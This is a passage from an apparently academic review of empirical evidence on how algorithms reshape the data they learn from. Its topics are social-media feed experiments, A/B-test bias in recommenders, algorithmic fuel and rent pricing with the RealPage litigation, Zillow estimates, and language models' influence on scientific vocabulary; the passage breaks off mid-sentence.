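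Publishers may respond more slowly still. *AI and the Collapse of the www* (Chan, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show how AI answers could reduce the supply of the material they draw on. In the model, fewer visits mean less money for new content and less information about which sources people value. Conventional search then gets worse, and more people turn to AI answers. An experiment that hides overviews from a few hundred people cannot test for this feedback loop, because it barely changes any publisher's income.

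## Randomised experiments on feeds and recommendations

Experiments on social media feeds and video recommenders can measure three different things:

- **Exposure and behaviour:** what people see, click and watch.
- **Attitudes:** what they believe or prefer afterwards.
- **Retraining effects:** how the system changes once it learns from the altered behaviour.

An experiment covers the whole feedback loop only if it measures the effects of retraining. Most experiments don't, because an algorithm that serves a few thousand participants still learns mainly from millions of other users. A platform can also have a lot of performative power over how long people watch and little over how warmly they feel towards a political party.

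### The 2020 election experiments

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month experiment during the 2020 US election campaign. Some consenting Facebook and Instagram users got a reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, while the control group kept the platforms' usual ranking algorithms.

People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw about 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources. They also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet their political knowledge, polarisation on issues and affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party and its supporters) did not change significantly.

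Two related experiments reduced exposure to particular kinds of content. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a trial with 23,377 Facebook users, in which researchers cut exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third. Participants saw more content from the other side, but none of eight attitude measures changed detectably. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cut of about 70% in exposure to sources that repeatedly publish misinformation had no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had previously seen a lot of content from such sources.

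### The dispute over Facebook's baseline

Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with Facebook's algorithm as it ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the algorithm changed during this period. Meta, which owns Facebook, made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to limit the spread of misinformation about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes in their article.

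Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta and found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. The control group may therefore have seen less untrustworthy content than usual. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Readers could wrongly assume that this gap applied in normal times.

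To estimate roughly how much the changes could matter, we can index the share of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed to 100, which puts the algorithmic feed at 59.1.

| Assumption about the emergency changes | Score of the normal algorithm | Gap from the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| They had no effect | 59.1 | 41% |
| They cut the share by 24% from 3 November (51 of the 91 days) | 68.3 | 32% |
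| They cut the share by 24% throughout | 77.8 | 22% |

In every row, the normal algorithm still shows less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. But the calculation assumes that the changes caused the whole 24% fall and did not affect the chronological feed. It also mixes two definitions of untrustworthy content, because Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from sources with repeated misinformation reports.

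Guess and colleagues respond to this kind of objection in their article by acknowledging that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Their comparison remains valid for the algorithm that ran, because both groups were studied over the same weeks. However, it can't show how the chronological feed compares with Facebook's algorithm in an ordinary month, and the same limit applies to the results on attitudes.

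Platforms do not register changes to their algorithms the way researchers often register their plans before an experiment. The public still does not know the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knew researchers were studying it could improve its algorithm just while the study ran.

Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that a chronological feed is a poor benchmark unless researchers specify which posts it can include. A feed of only friends' original posts would probably perform very differently from one that also includes groups, pages and reshared posts.

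### Moving hostile posts up or down

Outside researchers can run experiments without a platform's cooperation by changing pages in the user's browser, as Powermeter did for search. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used this approach on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2024. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers classified a post as hostile if it showed at least four of the eight.

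The 1,256 participants took part in one of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. Everyone's feed stayed unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven days, the extension moved hostile posts down for some participants and added more of them for others.

| Result compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | More hostile posts (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
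| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, survey after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Warmth towards the other party, questions in the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Anger, questions in the feed | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

The warmth scale runs from 0 to 100 degrees. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.1-degree increase runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be very small. Still, warmth moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The researchers detected no effect on time spent, reposts or likes. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few are likely to have guessed what answers the researchers expected.

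The follow-up survey came the day after the experiment, and by then the changes in emotions were no longer detectable. Nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted. The experiment also took place during an election campaign and included only people whose feeds were at least 5% political.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer and larger test. From September 2024 to February 2025, an extension controlled the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users. It gave 2,729 people the normal feeds and divided another 6,657 among five alternatives. Two of these ranked posts by qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one also moved insults and outrage down. The other three added news from credible outlets, posts that challenge stereotypes about the parties, or political posts likely to interest both sides.

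Across all five alternatives, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues' figure of 2.1 degrees covers only warmth towards the other party, so the two results are not directly comparable. Daily time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

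A simple comparison of two groups would need about 21,500 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.027 standard deviations, although using each person's earlier answers reduces that number. The final survey had only 3,739 responses. The researchers had also named ten main outcomes in advance, and polarisation was one of three that changed significantly. All five alternatives moved polarisation in the same direction, which supports the result, though only two did so significantly on their own.

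### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Piccardi and colleagues tested a ranking they had designed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied X's own ranking in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, using a setting that lets people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks.

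Before the experiment, about three-quarters of participants used the algorithmic feed and the rest used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off. The table gives both effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
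| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The first four effects of switching the algorithmic feed on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. In the simplest comparison, people who switched to the algorithmic feed were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

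This gives a lower bound on X's performative power. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, X could change at least 7.4 in every 100 people's opinions of Zelensky by switching the algorithm on. Across all participants, most of whom already had it on, the bound falls to about 1.8 in 100. Both figures assume that one participant's feed setting doesn't affect another's opinions.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry partly to the accounts people follow. In the algorithmic feed, posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often than in the chronological one, and posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic one followed at least one conservative account in the study's list, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. People who switched the algorithm off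 did not unfollow the accounts they already followed, so their feeds kept some of the algorithm's influence.

The researchers also checked what people's chronological feeds would contain after the experiment. Using the algorithm had increased the share of posts from conservative accounts in those feeds by 9 percentage points, or 60%. This conflicts with the distribution map, because the same feed rule led to different data depending on which rule people had used before. The result comes from the minority of participants who installed a browser extension, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

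The two groups had also chosen their original feeds. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in personality.

The researchers who ran the X experiment suggest that lasting changes in whom people follow help explain why the Facebook experiment, which switched an algorithm off, found no effects. This explanation is plausible for opinions about policy, but it is not needed for affective polarisation, which did not change on X even when the researchers switched the algorithm on.

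### A copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a video site that resembled YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Their four experiments included 8,883 people. In the first three, each participant watched an opening video and then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in all. One algorithm recommended two videos from each side of the issue, while the other recommended three that agreed with the video just watched and one that disagreed.

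The slanted algorithm led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives to choose them 12 points less often. If people had picked at random, the change would have been about 12 points in each group, so the mix of videos on offer could account for the whole effect.

The researchers measured policy attitudes on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Most effects were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where the slanted algorithm made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who began with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the sample. Among moderates, some effects of the opening video itself were two or three times that size, so the attitude questions could register a change.

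The fourth experiment tested the idea that recommenders lead people to ever more extreme material. It gave people a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or did not, and found no difference in attitudes between the two groups.

Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, so Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from months or years of viewing. They also do not rule out effects on a small, susceptible group. The site did not learn from participants' earlier viewing, and nobody made new videos in response to its recommendations, so the design leaves out the feedback loop in the simulations of recommenders.

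### Why attitudes change less than exposure

A large percentage change in exposure can involve very few posts. The average user in Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues' data saw little content from untrustworthy sources, so cutting it by 70% barely altered the feed. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, hostile posts made up 10.6% of the average feed, so cutting them by 91% removed nearly a tenth of what people saw. But the number of posts removed can't be the whole explanation, because people who had seen many untrustworthy posts did not change their attitudes either.

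Replacing an entire algorithm also changes many things at once. Facebook's chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy content but less uncivil language, and any effects of the two on polarisation could have cancelled out. In a comment for Science Media Centre Spain on Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, an expert argues that reducing hostility has measurable effects, while adjusting the balance of political views often does little. The trial with like-minded sources fits this argument poorly, since it also reduced uncivil language and found no effect, though the reduction may have been too small.

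People form political attitudes over many years, and Tech Policy Press notes that these attitudes generally do not respond to short-term product changes. Immediate reactions are much easier to produce. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* asked Twitter users how they felt after individual posts. They felt better about their own side and worse about the other after posts chosen by the platform's engagement-based algorithm than after posts from a chronological timeline. The paper says it is unclear whether these reactions last.

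Some attitudes also change more easily than others. In seven weeks, X's algorithm shifted opinions about current events but not party loyalty. A study that measures only party loyalty could therefore find no effect even if the algorithm had changed people's views on a war.

Finally, these trials, like the search experiments, were too small to give content producers a reason to change their content. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarisation more if a whole platform used them, because journalists and politicians might post different material and because users influence one another. Their design could not test this prediction.

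### Users who try to train the algorithm

Users may also respond to what they believe an algorithm will learn from them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this with 750 people and a music player they had built. Participants first listened as they normally would. Before a second session, the researchers gave each person one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned people's tastes. The descriptions did not affect which songs the player offered.

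People who read that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who read that it relied on listening time. The researchers also told half of the participants that they would receive personalised recommendations at the end. These people behaved differently from the rest on almost every measure, which suggests they were trying to improve their recommendations and not simply following the instructions.

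In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they did similar things on real platforms. Some ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar recommendations. Others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods. Unlike the applicants in the usual models of strategic classification, these listeners mostly wanted the algorithm to classify them correctly. Even so, their clicks did not accurately reflect their tastes.

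Participants changed their behaviour when only the description of the algorithm changed, which complicates any measurement of sensitivity. A news story about how a platform ranks videos could have the same effect. If users do not know about a change to the algorithm, their response may be smaller at first than it would be later. The experiment shows that people adapt, but it used a short session with explicit instructions, so it cannot show how much they adapt on Spotify or TikTok.

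### When two algorithms learn from the same data

Platforms usually compare recommenders with an A/B test, which randomly gives some users a new algorithm and the others the old one. The aim is to estimate the difference between giving everyone the new algorithm and giving everyone the old one, which *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls the global treatment effect. If both algorithms retrain on data from all users, each affects the other's results. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias.

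Suppose the new algorithm tries out unfamiliar videos and the old one recommends only established ones:

1. The new algorithm shows unfamiliar videos to its users and discovers that some are popular.
2. The platform adds those users' clicks to the shared training data.
3. The old algorithm retrains on the shared data and starts recommending the popular new videos, which it would not have found alone.
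4. Its users watch more, so the old algorithm looks better than it would if it served the whole platform.
5. The new algorithm learns partly from the old one's users, who saw few unfamiliar videos, so it looks worse than it would if it served everyone.

This example uses made-up numbers and a simplified version of Brennan and colleagues' model to show how large the error can be. Without recent data, users would watch an average of 30 minutes a day with the old algorithm and 28 with the new one, because the new one recommends some videos that turn out to be unpopular. Recent data from a whole platform adds 10 minutes if it comes from users of the old algorithm and 16 if it comes from users of the new one. Half as much data adds half as many minutes.

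| Design | Old algorithm | New algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each serves the whole platform (the true comparison) | 40 | 44 | +4 |
| Half the users each, shared data | 43 | 41 | −2 |
| Half the users each, separate data | 35 | 36 | +1 |
| 90% old and 10% new, separate data | 39 | 29.6 | −9.4 |
| 10% each, separate data | 31 | 29.6 | −1.4 |

With shared data, each algorithm gains 13 minutes (5 from the old algorithm's users and 8 from the new one's). The test therefore measures only the minutes lost by trying unfamiliar videos, so the platform would reject the better algorithm.

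Training each algorithm only on its own users' data stops this exchange, and in the third row it restores the correct sign. But each algorithm now has half the data it would have in normal use, and the estimate is too small. The problem is worse when the groups are unequal, as in the fourth row, where the new algorithm looks bad mainly because it lacks data. Brennan and colleagues describe a partial remedy, comparing two groups of equal size and leaving everyone else out of the analysis. In the last row, this removes most of the error, but the shortage of data remains. The example probably exaggerates the effect of that shortage, since the first data a recommender receives usually help more than later data.

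Another approach is to cluster users with similar tastes and give everyone in a cluster the same algorithm. Each algorithm can then keep all the data, because the users who matter most to its recommendations are in its own group. In the example, perfect clusters would recover the full 4 minutes. If a fifth of the useful data still came from the other group, the estimate would be 1.6 minutes. Clustering also leaves fewer independent units to compare, so the estimate is less precise.

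A stricter design divides the videos as well as the users, so each group sees only its own half of the catalogue. This separates the groups more completely but gives each algorithm fewer videos to recommend. The analyst must then assume a rule for predicting how each algorithm would perform with the full catalogue.

Brennan and colleagues looked for symbiosis bias in a test on a recommender with millions of users. The platform had assigned whole countries to either its usual algorithm or one that promoted recently published content. Countries that kept the usual algorithm engaged more with the promoted content during the test if their earlier viewing had overlapped more with that of the treated countries. This would be expected if the usual algorithm had learned from the treated countries' data. However, the platform did not randomise this overlap, so shared languages or links between users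 could explain part of the pattern.

Brennan and colleagues argue that when an algorithm learns from behaviour it has changed, the result is part of the algorithm's effect, and a test should include it. To measure that effect, an investigator has to let each algorithm learn from its own users' behaviour but not from that of other algorithms' users. This requires control over the platform's training data as well as its recommendations. An outsider can rearrange a page with a browser extension, but the extension does not provide that control.

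## Before-and-after studies of prices, home values and written language

Landlords and fuel stations usually choose their own pricing software rather than being assigned it at random. Researchers therefore have to estimate its effect on prices from records of who adopted it and when, and how prices changed afterward.

### Comparing adopters with non-adopters

Suppose the average profit margin rises from 8 to 10 cents a litre at fuel stations that adopt pricing software, and from 8 to 9 at other stations. Under difference-in-differences, the method used in the study of Wikipedia traffic, the estimated effect of the software is the extra cent. That estimate is wrong if owners bought the software mainly for stations where they already expected business to improve.

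One remedy is an instrumental variable, something that affects who adopts but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose brand A helps its stations pay for the software and brand B does not, so 60% of A's stations adopt it and 10% of B's do. If margins rise by 0.5 cents more at brand A than at brand B, the estimated effect of adoption is 0.5 cents divided by the 50-percentage-point gap in adoption, or 1 cent. But if brand A also signed a cheaper supply contract that year, the estimate would wrongly include those savings. Researchers usually cannot rule out such connections from the data alone.

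### Fuel prices in Germany

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German fuel stations, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. Germany's price-disclosure rules gave them detailed price data, but no public record showed which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from how each station set its prices.

Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain the method in a shorter article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. For each station, they looked for the week with the sharpest change in each of four markers:

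- the number of price changes per day
- the speed of its response to competitors' price changes
- its response to changes in the price of crude oil
- its response to local weather

They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were advertising the software widely.

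Their instrument was the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, a stand-in for support from the brand's headquarters. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but the effect depended on local competition.

| Local market | Effect on margins |
|---|---|
| Station with no local competitor | No increase |
| Two or three stations, only some adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all adopt | Almost 40% higher than where none adopt |

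*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025), a survey of the field, gives a figure of 28% from the same study, but only for markets with two stations. Margins are a small part of the price. If a station's margin is 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, a 40% increase in the margin raises the price by about 2%.

The comparison with monopoly stations suggests that margins rose because competition weakened. If the software had only predicted demand better, or if headquarters had cut every station's costs at the same time, stations without competitors should have gained too. The results also illustrate a point from the theory of performative power: a station that adopted the software alone had no detectable effect on margins, but all the stations in a market adopting it together had a large one.

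The main weakness is that the researchers inferred adoption from behaviour. A station might change its pricing because it has a new manager, and some stations that use the software may show no sharp break in theirs. Missed adopters can make an instrumental-variable estimate too large. In the example of brands A and B, if the markers detected only half the adopters, the measured gap in adoption would be 25 percentage points instead of 50, and the estimated effect would double to 2 cents.

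In markets where every station adopted, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. This resembles the punishments that Q-learning programs learned in simulations, although Bichler and colleagues find little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any fuel brand or software company. They also could not observe which software each station used, so they cannot say whether competing stations shared one supplier's algorithm. Such sharing would complicate any threshold applied to firms one at a time.

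### Rental software in the United States

Rental software recommends a rent for each apartment. RealPage, the largest supplier, sold a product called YieldStar and bought its main competitor, Lease Rent Options (LRO), in December 2017. Property managers reportedly accept 80 to 90% of the recommendations.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, had better information about adoption than the fuel researchers. They used archived industry surveys, press releases and social media to identify which management companies used each product and when they started. They combined this with annual rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 for buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. The sample had grown to 37,216 buildings by 2019, when about a quarter of them, containing 34% of the apartments, used the software.

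The software might raise rents by helping landlords coordinate or by detecting strong demand sooner, so higher rents alone would not show coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore worked out what each explanation predicts.

| What the software does | Adopters' rents in a recession | Adopters' rents in a recovery | As more nearby buildings adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds faster to demand | Lower than other landlords' | Higher | Adopters' rents and occupancy move in the same direction |
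| Maximises its users' joint profit | Higher | Higher | Adopters' rents rise and occupancy falls |

During the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords using the software charged less than comparable landlords and filled more apartments. In the recovery they charged more and had more vacancies. The results were similar when the researchers used the software's popularity in other cities where the same management company worked as an instrument for adoption. The lower rents in the recession are strong evidence that the software responds faster to changes in demand.

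But adopters also charged more, and had lower occupancy, in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same product. A faster response to demand cannot produce this combination by itself. Higher costs in those neighbourhoods could, so the researchers added a test based on a model of how renters choose apartments. They applied it to ten cities in four steps:

1. Estimate how renters respond to rents and features, using the building data and census surveys.
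2. Calculate two markups (rent minus the cost of supplying the apartment) for each building: the one that would maximise its owner's own profit, and the one that would maximise the joint profit of everyone using the same software.
3. Subtract each markup from the actual rent to find the cost it implies.
4. Check which set of implied costs is less closely related to factors that should affect markups but not costs, such as the number of similar buildings nearby.

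Before the merger, joint profit maximisation fitted better both among YieldStar users (test statistic 2.93) and among LRO users (2.67), where values above 1.96 are statistically significant. The researchers found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. After the merger, the test for full coordination among all RealPage users was inconclusive, with a statistic of 1.48, and the company had not yet combined the two systems.

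The difference between the two markups averaged $25 per apartment per month in 2019. This is the estimated effect of coordination, and it excludes the faster response to demand, which lowered rents in some years. Across about 4.2 million apartments it comes to $105 million a month, or roughly $1.26 billion a year. (The paper gives $1.5 billion a year, which does not match its monthly figure.)

The main threat to this estimate is an error in the model of renters or costs. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue in a PYMNTS article that fixed capacity can explain why the estimate is so small. When most apartments are full, a landlord has little room for tenants who leave a rival after a rent increase, so the two have less to gain from coordinating. Sharing data might raise rents even if each landlord pursued only its own profit. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and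 colleagues, 2026) begins to separate this effect from collusion.

Calder-Wang and Kim did not have access to the software. They tested whether rents looked like those of landlords maximising their profits together, not whether anyone had agreed to do so or broken the law.

### Why the White House estimate was higher

*The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, published by the White House Council of Economic Advisers in December 2024, estimated that coordination through RealPage's software cost renters $70 a month, or 4% of rent, in the buildings that used it. It put the total for 2023 at $3.8 billion.

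| | White House economists | Calder-Wang and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the estimate | 2023 | 2019 |
| Rent data | One average per metropolitan area | Individual buildings in ten cities |
| Coordination | Assumed | Tested against independent pricing |
| Cost per apartment per month | $70 | $25 |
| Annual total | $3.8 billion | About $1.26 billion |

Both totals cover a little over 4 million apartments, so most of the gap comes from the cost per apartment. The White House economists took their measures of demand from a 2024 draft of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper, according to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024). In that draft, a 1% rent increase at a single building reduced its number of renters by 4.79%, while a 1% increase at all apartments reduced their number of renters by 1.93%. These figures, called elasticities, fell to 3.26% and 1.30% in the 2026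 version.

Revising the elasticities raises the estimated cost of coordination, so it does not explain the lower estimate. For a rent of $1,750 in a city where one product sets the rents of 20% of apartments, the White House method gives a cost of about $63 with the old elasticities and $106 with the new ones. The cost rises because landlords gain more by coordinating when renters are less sensitive to price.

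A more likely reason is the difference in method. The White House economists assumed that if 20% of apartments use a product, their owners face an elasticity one-fifth of the way from a single building's to the whole market's. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated with a model where renters go when they leave a building. They found that 79% move to housing outside the dataset, mostly smaller rental properties. The other 21% move to another building in the dataset, and many of those buildings use different software or none. Landlords who coordinate therefore recover few of the renters they lose, which limits how far they can profitably raise rents. Rents also differed between 2019 and 2023, but the published figures do not show how much of the gap this explains.

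Both teams say their totals are probably lower bounds, because landlords without the software may also raise rents when their competitors do. This holds only if the software caused the coordination, and the White House economists acknowledge that the cost should not count as an effect of the algorithm if landlords would have coordinated anyway. They also cite Calder-Wang and Kim's work to support their assumption that landlords coordinated, so the two estimates are not independent evidence of coordination.

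### The RealPage litigation

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and settled in November 2025. The settlement bars RealPage's software from using competitively sensitive information to set rents, according to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

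Under the settlement, RealPage must stop using competitors' non-public information when it calculates rents and stop training its models on data from active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). WSOC-TV reports that the company did not have to admit wrongdoing.

Renters brought a separate class action in Tennessee, and a federal court has approved a settlement of nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). It covers people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the court has not decided who is right and that the companies deny wrongdoing. The fund is less than a third of Calder-Wang and Kim's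 estimate of one year's cost, but it does not measure the effect on rents because the size of a settlement also reflects the risks of going to trial.

Several states are still pursuing claims. North Carolina's case was still active when the judge approved the federal settlement. A group of states has asked the court there to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal ends their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In Tennessee, a judge has ruled that the attorneys general of Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington and the District of Columbia can seek fines and court orders. The renters' settlements bar them from claiming on behalf of residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*.

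California and New York passed laws against rent-setting software in October 2025, and cities including Philadelphia and Seattle have adopted ordinances, according to Fortune (2025). None of the settlements required a court to determine how much the software had raised rents.

### Zillow's home-value estimates

Zillow, a US property website, publishes an estimate, called a Zestimate, of each home's value. Sellers can use it to set an asking price, and Zillow then uses asking and sale prices to update its estimates for that home and similar ones. An error in a Zestimate could therefore influence the prices Zillow uses to calculate later estimates.

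Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, tested each step of this feedback loop. They collected data on about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. This gave them the estimates people had seen at the time, which they could not have gotten from Zillow's graphs of past values because Zillow recalculates those values when it changes the algorithm.

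A desirable home can have both a high estimate and a high asking price. To isolate the estimate's effect, the researchers used three updates to Zillow's algorithm, in April, June and October 2019, as instruments. Each update abruptly changed how the algorithm valued features such as floor area. The method assumes that buyers and sellers did not change their own valuations of those features in the same way at the same time.

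A 1% higher Zestimate before listing raised the asking price by 0.73%. After listing, a 1% higher Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.08%, holding the asking price fixed. For a $400,000 home, an estimate that is 10% too high before listing adds about $29,000 to the asking price. If the updated estimate after listing is also 10% too high, it adds about $3,200 to the sale price at a given asking price.

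The evidence for the first effect is much stronger. Using only homes listed within about a month of an update lowered the estimate to 0.58%, which is still large. The sale-price estimate comes from 1,059 sales, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.005% to 0.16%. Excluding the June update lowered that estimate to 0.05%, and it was no longer statistically significant.

To see whether errors would build up, Fu and colleagues simulated a market of 10,000 similar homes and raised the homes' estimated values by an average of 20%. Asking and sale prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 simulated weeks. As in the price forecast with ε = 0.5, each round passed on only part of the error. Random errors in individual estimates also tended to cancel out, because the algorithm averages the prices of many comparable homes.

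The simulation may make errors fade too quickly, because it includes the direct effect of a Zestimate on the sale price but leaves out any effect of a higher asking price. If sellers who ask for more also get more, sales will pass on more of the error. Even if each round passed on 73% of the error, the figure for asking prices, a 20% error would still fall below 1% after ten rounds.

The researchers also looked for persistent errors in real prices after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. They identified postcodes where homes already on the market in March 2020 sold for unexpectedly high or low prices relative to their asking prices. Among homes listed in May and June, sale prices were about 5% higher in the high-price postcodes than in the low-price ones, after adjusting for the homes' features. By September and October the gap was about 2% and not statistically significant. This fits the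 simulation, but the original disturbances may have been temporary for reasons unrelated to Zillow. All the postcodes had Zestimates, so the comparison can't show how quickly prices would have recovered without them.

### Language models and scientific vocabulary

Researchers studying rents could compare landlords who used the software with those who did not. Researchers studying written English have almost no comparison group unaffected by language models, because ChatGPT has been publicly available since November 2022 and even people who never use it read text it helped to write.

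Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, used a projected trend in place of a control group. They analysed more than 15 million biomedical abstracts published from 2010 to 2024. They predicted how often each word would appear in 2024 by extending its trend from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much influence.

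Suppose a word appears in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.2% in 2022. If it kept rising by 0.2 percentage points a year, it would reach 1.6% in 2024. If it actually appears in 5% that year, the excess is 3.4 percentage points. If language models caused the whole excess, they influenced at least 3.4% of abstracts. The true share could be much higher, because a model can edit an abstract without adding that word.

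Kobak and colleagues looked for abstracts that contained at least one of a group of such words, and estimated that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024. The figure reached 40% in some combinations of field, country and journal. "Delves" was among the words whose use increased most sharply.

The estimate is a lower bound only if the projection is right. A word whose use was already accelerating would show an excess even without language models, and a change in the mix of authors, journals or subjects could also produce one. Kobak and colleagues checked this by applying their method to earlier years. The pandemic had also changed vocabulary abruptly, but mainly by adding words for its subject matter, such as "coronavirus". The excess words of 2024 were mostly verbs and adjectives that could appear in a paper on any topic. This makes a change in research subjects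 an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out a simultaneous change in writing fashion.

The method also cannot distinguish an abstract that a model edited from one whose author picked up the word by reading such abstracts, and only the second shows a change in the author's own language.

Researchers can look for the second effect in speech. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, studied 22.1 million words of unscripted conversation from science and technology podcasts. Words that language models favour became moderately more common after 2022, while their synonyms showed no consistent rise or fall. The synonyms act as a partial control, since a change in what podcasters discuss should affect both sets of words. But the researchers chose words that were already reputed to be typical of AI, and some of these may have been becoming more popular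 anyway. They leave open whether the increase came from exposure to language models or from ordinary language change.

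## Field evidence from lending

A credit model can change a lender's data because applicants adapt to it, its decisions affect who defaults, or borrowers who learn their scores manage their debts differently. Researchers have deployed competing models to study how applicants adapt. Evidence on the effects of loan terms and published scores comes mostly from changes in prices or information, so it applies less directly to an AI lender.

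### An experiment with phone data in Kenya

Digital lenders in Kenya use applicants' phone records to decide whom to lend to. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites an estimate that 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time of the paper's experiment. It also cites a press report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rules, took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

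The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of how people used their phones. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans. Instead, they paid people according to what an algorithm predicted about them, such as their income, which most had already reported in a survey. Each participant received one of three kinds of weekly challenge:

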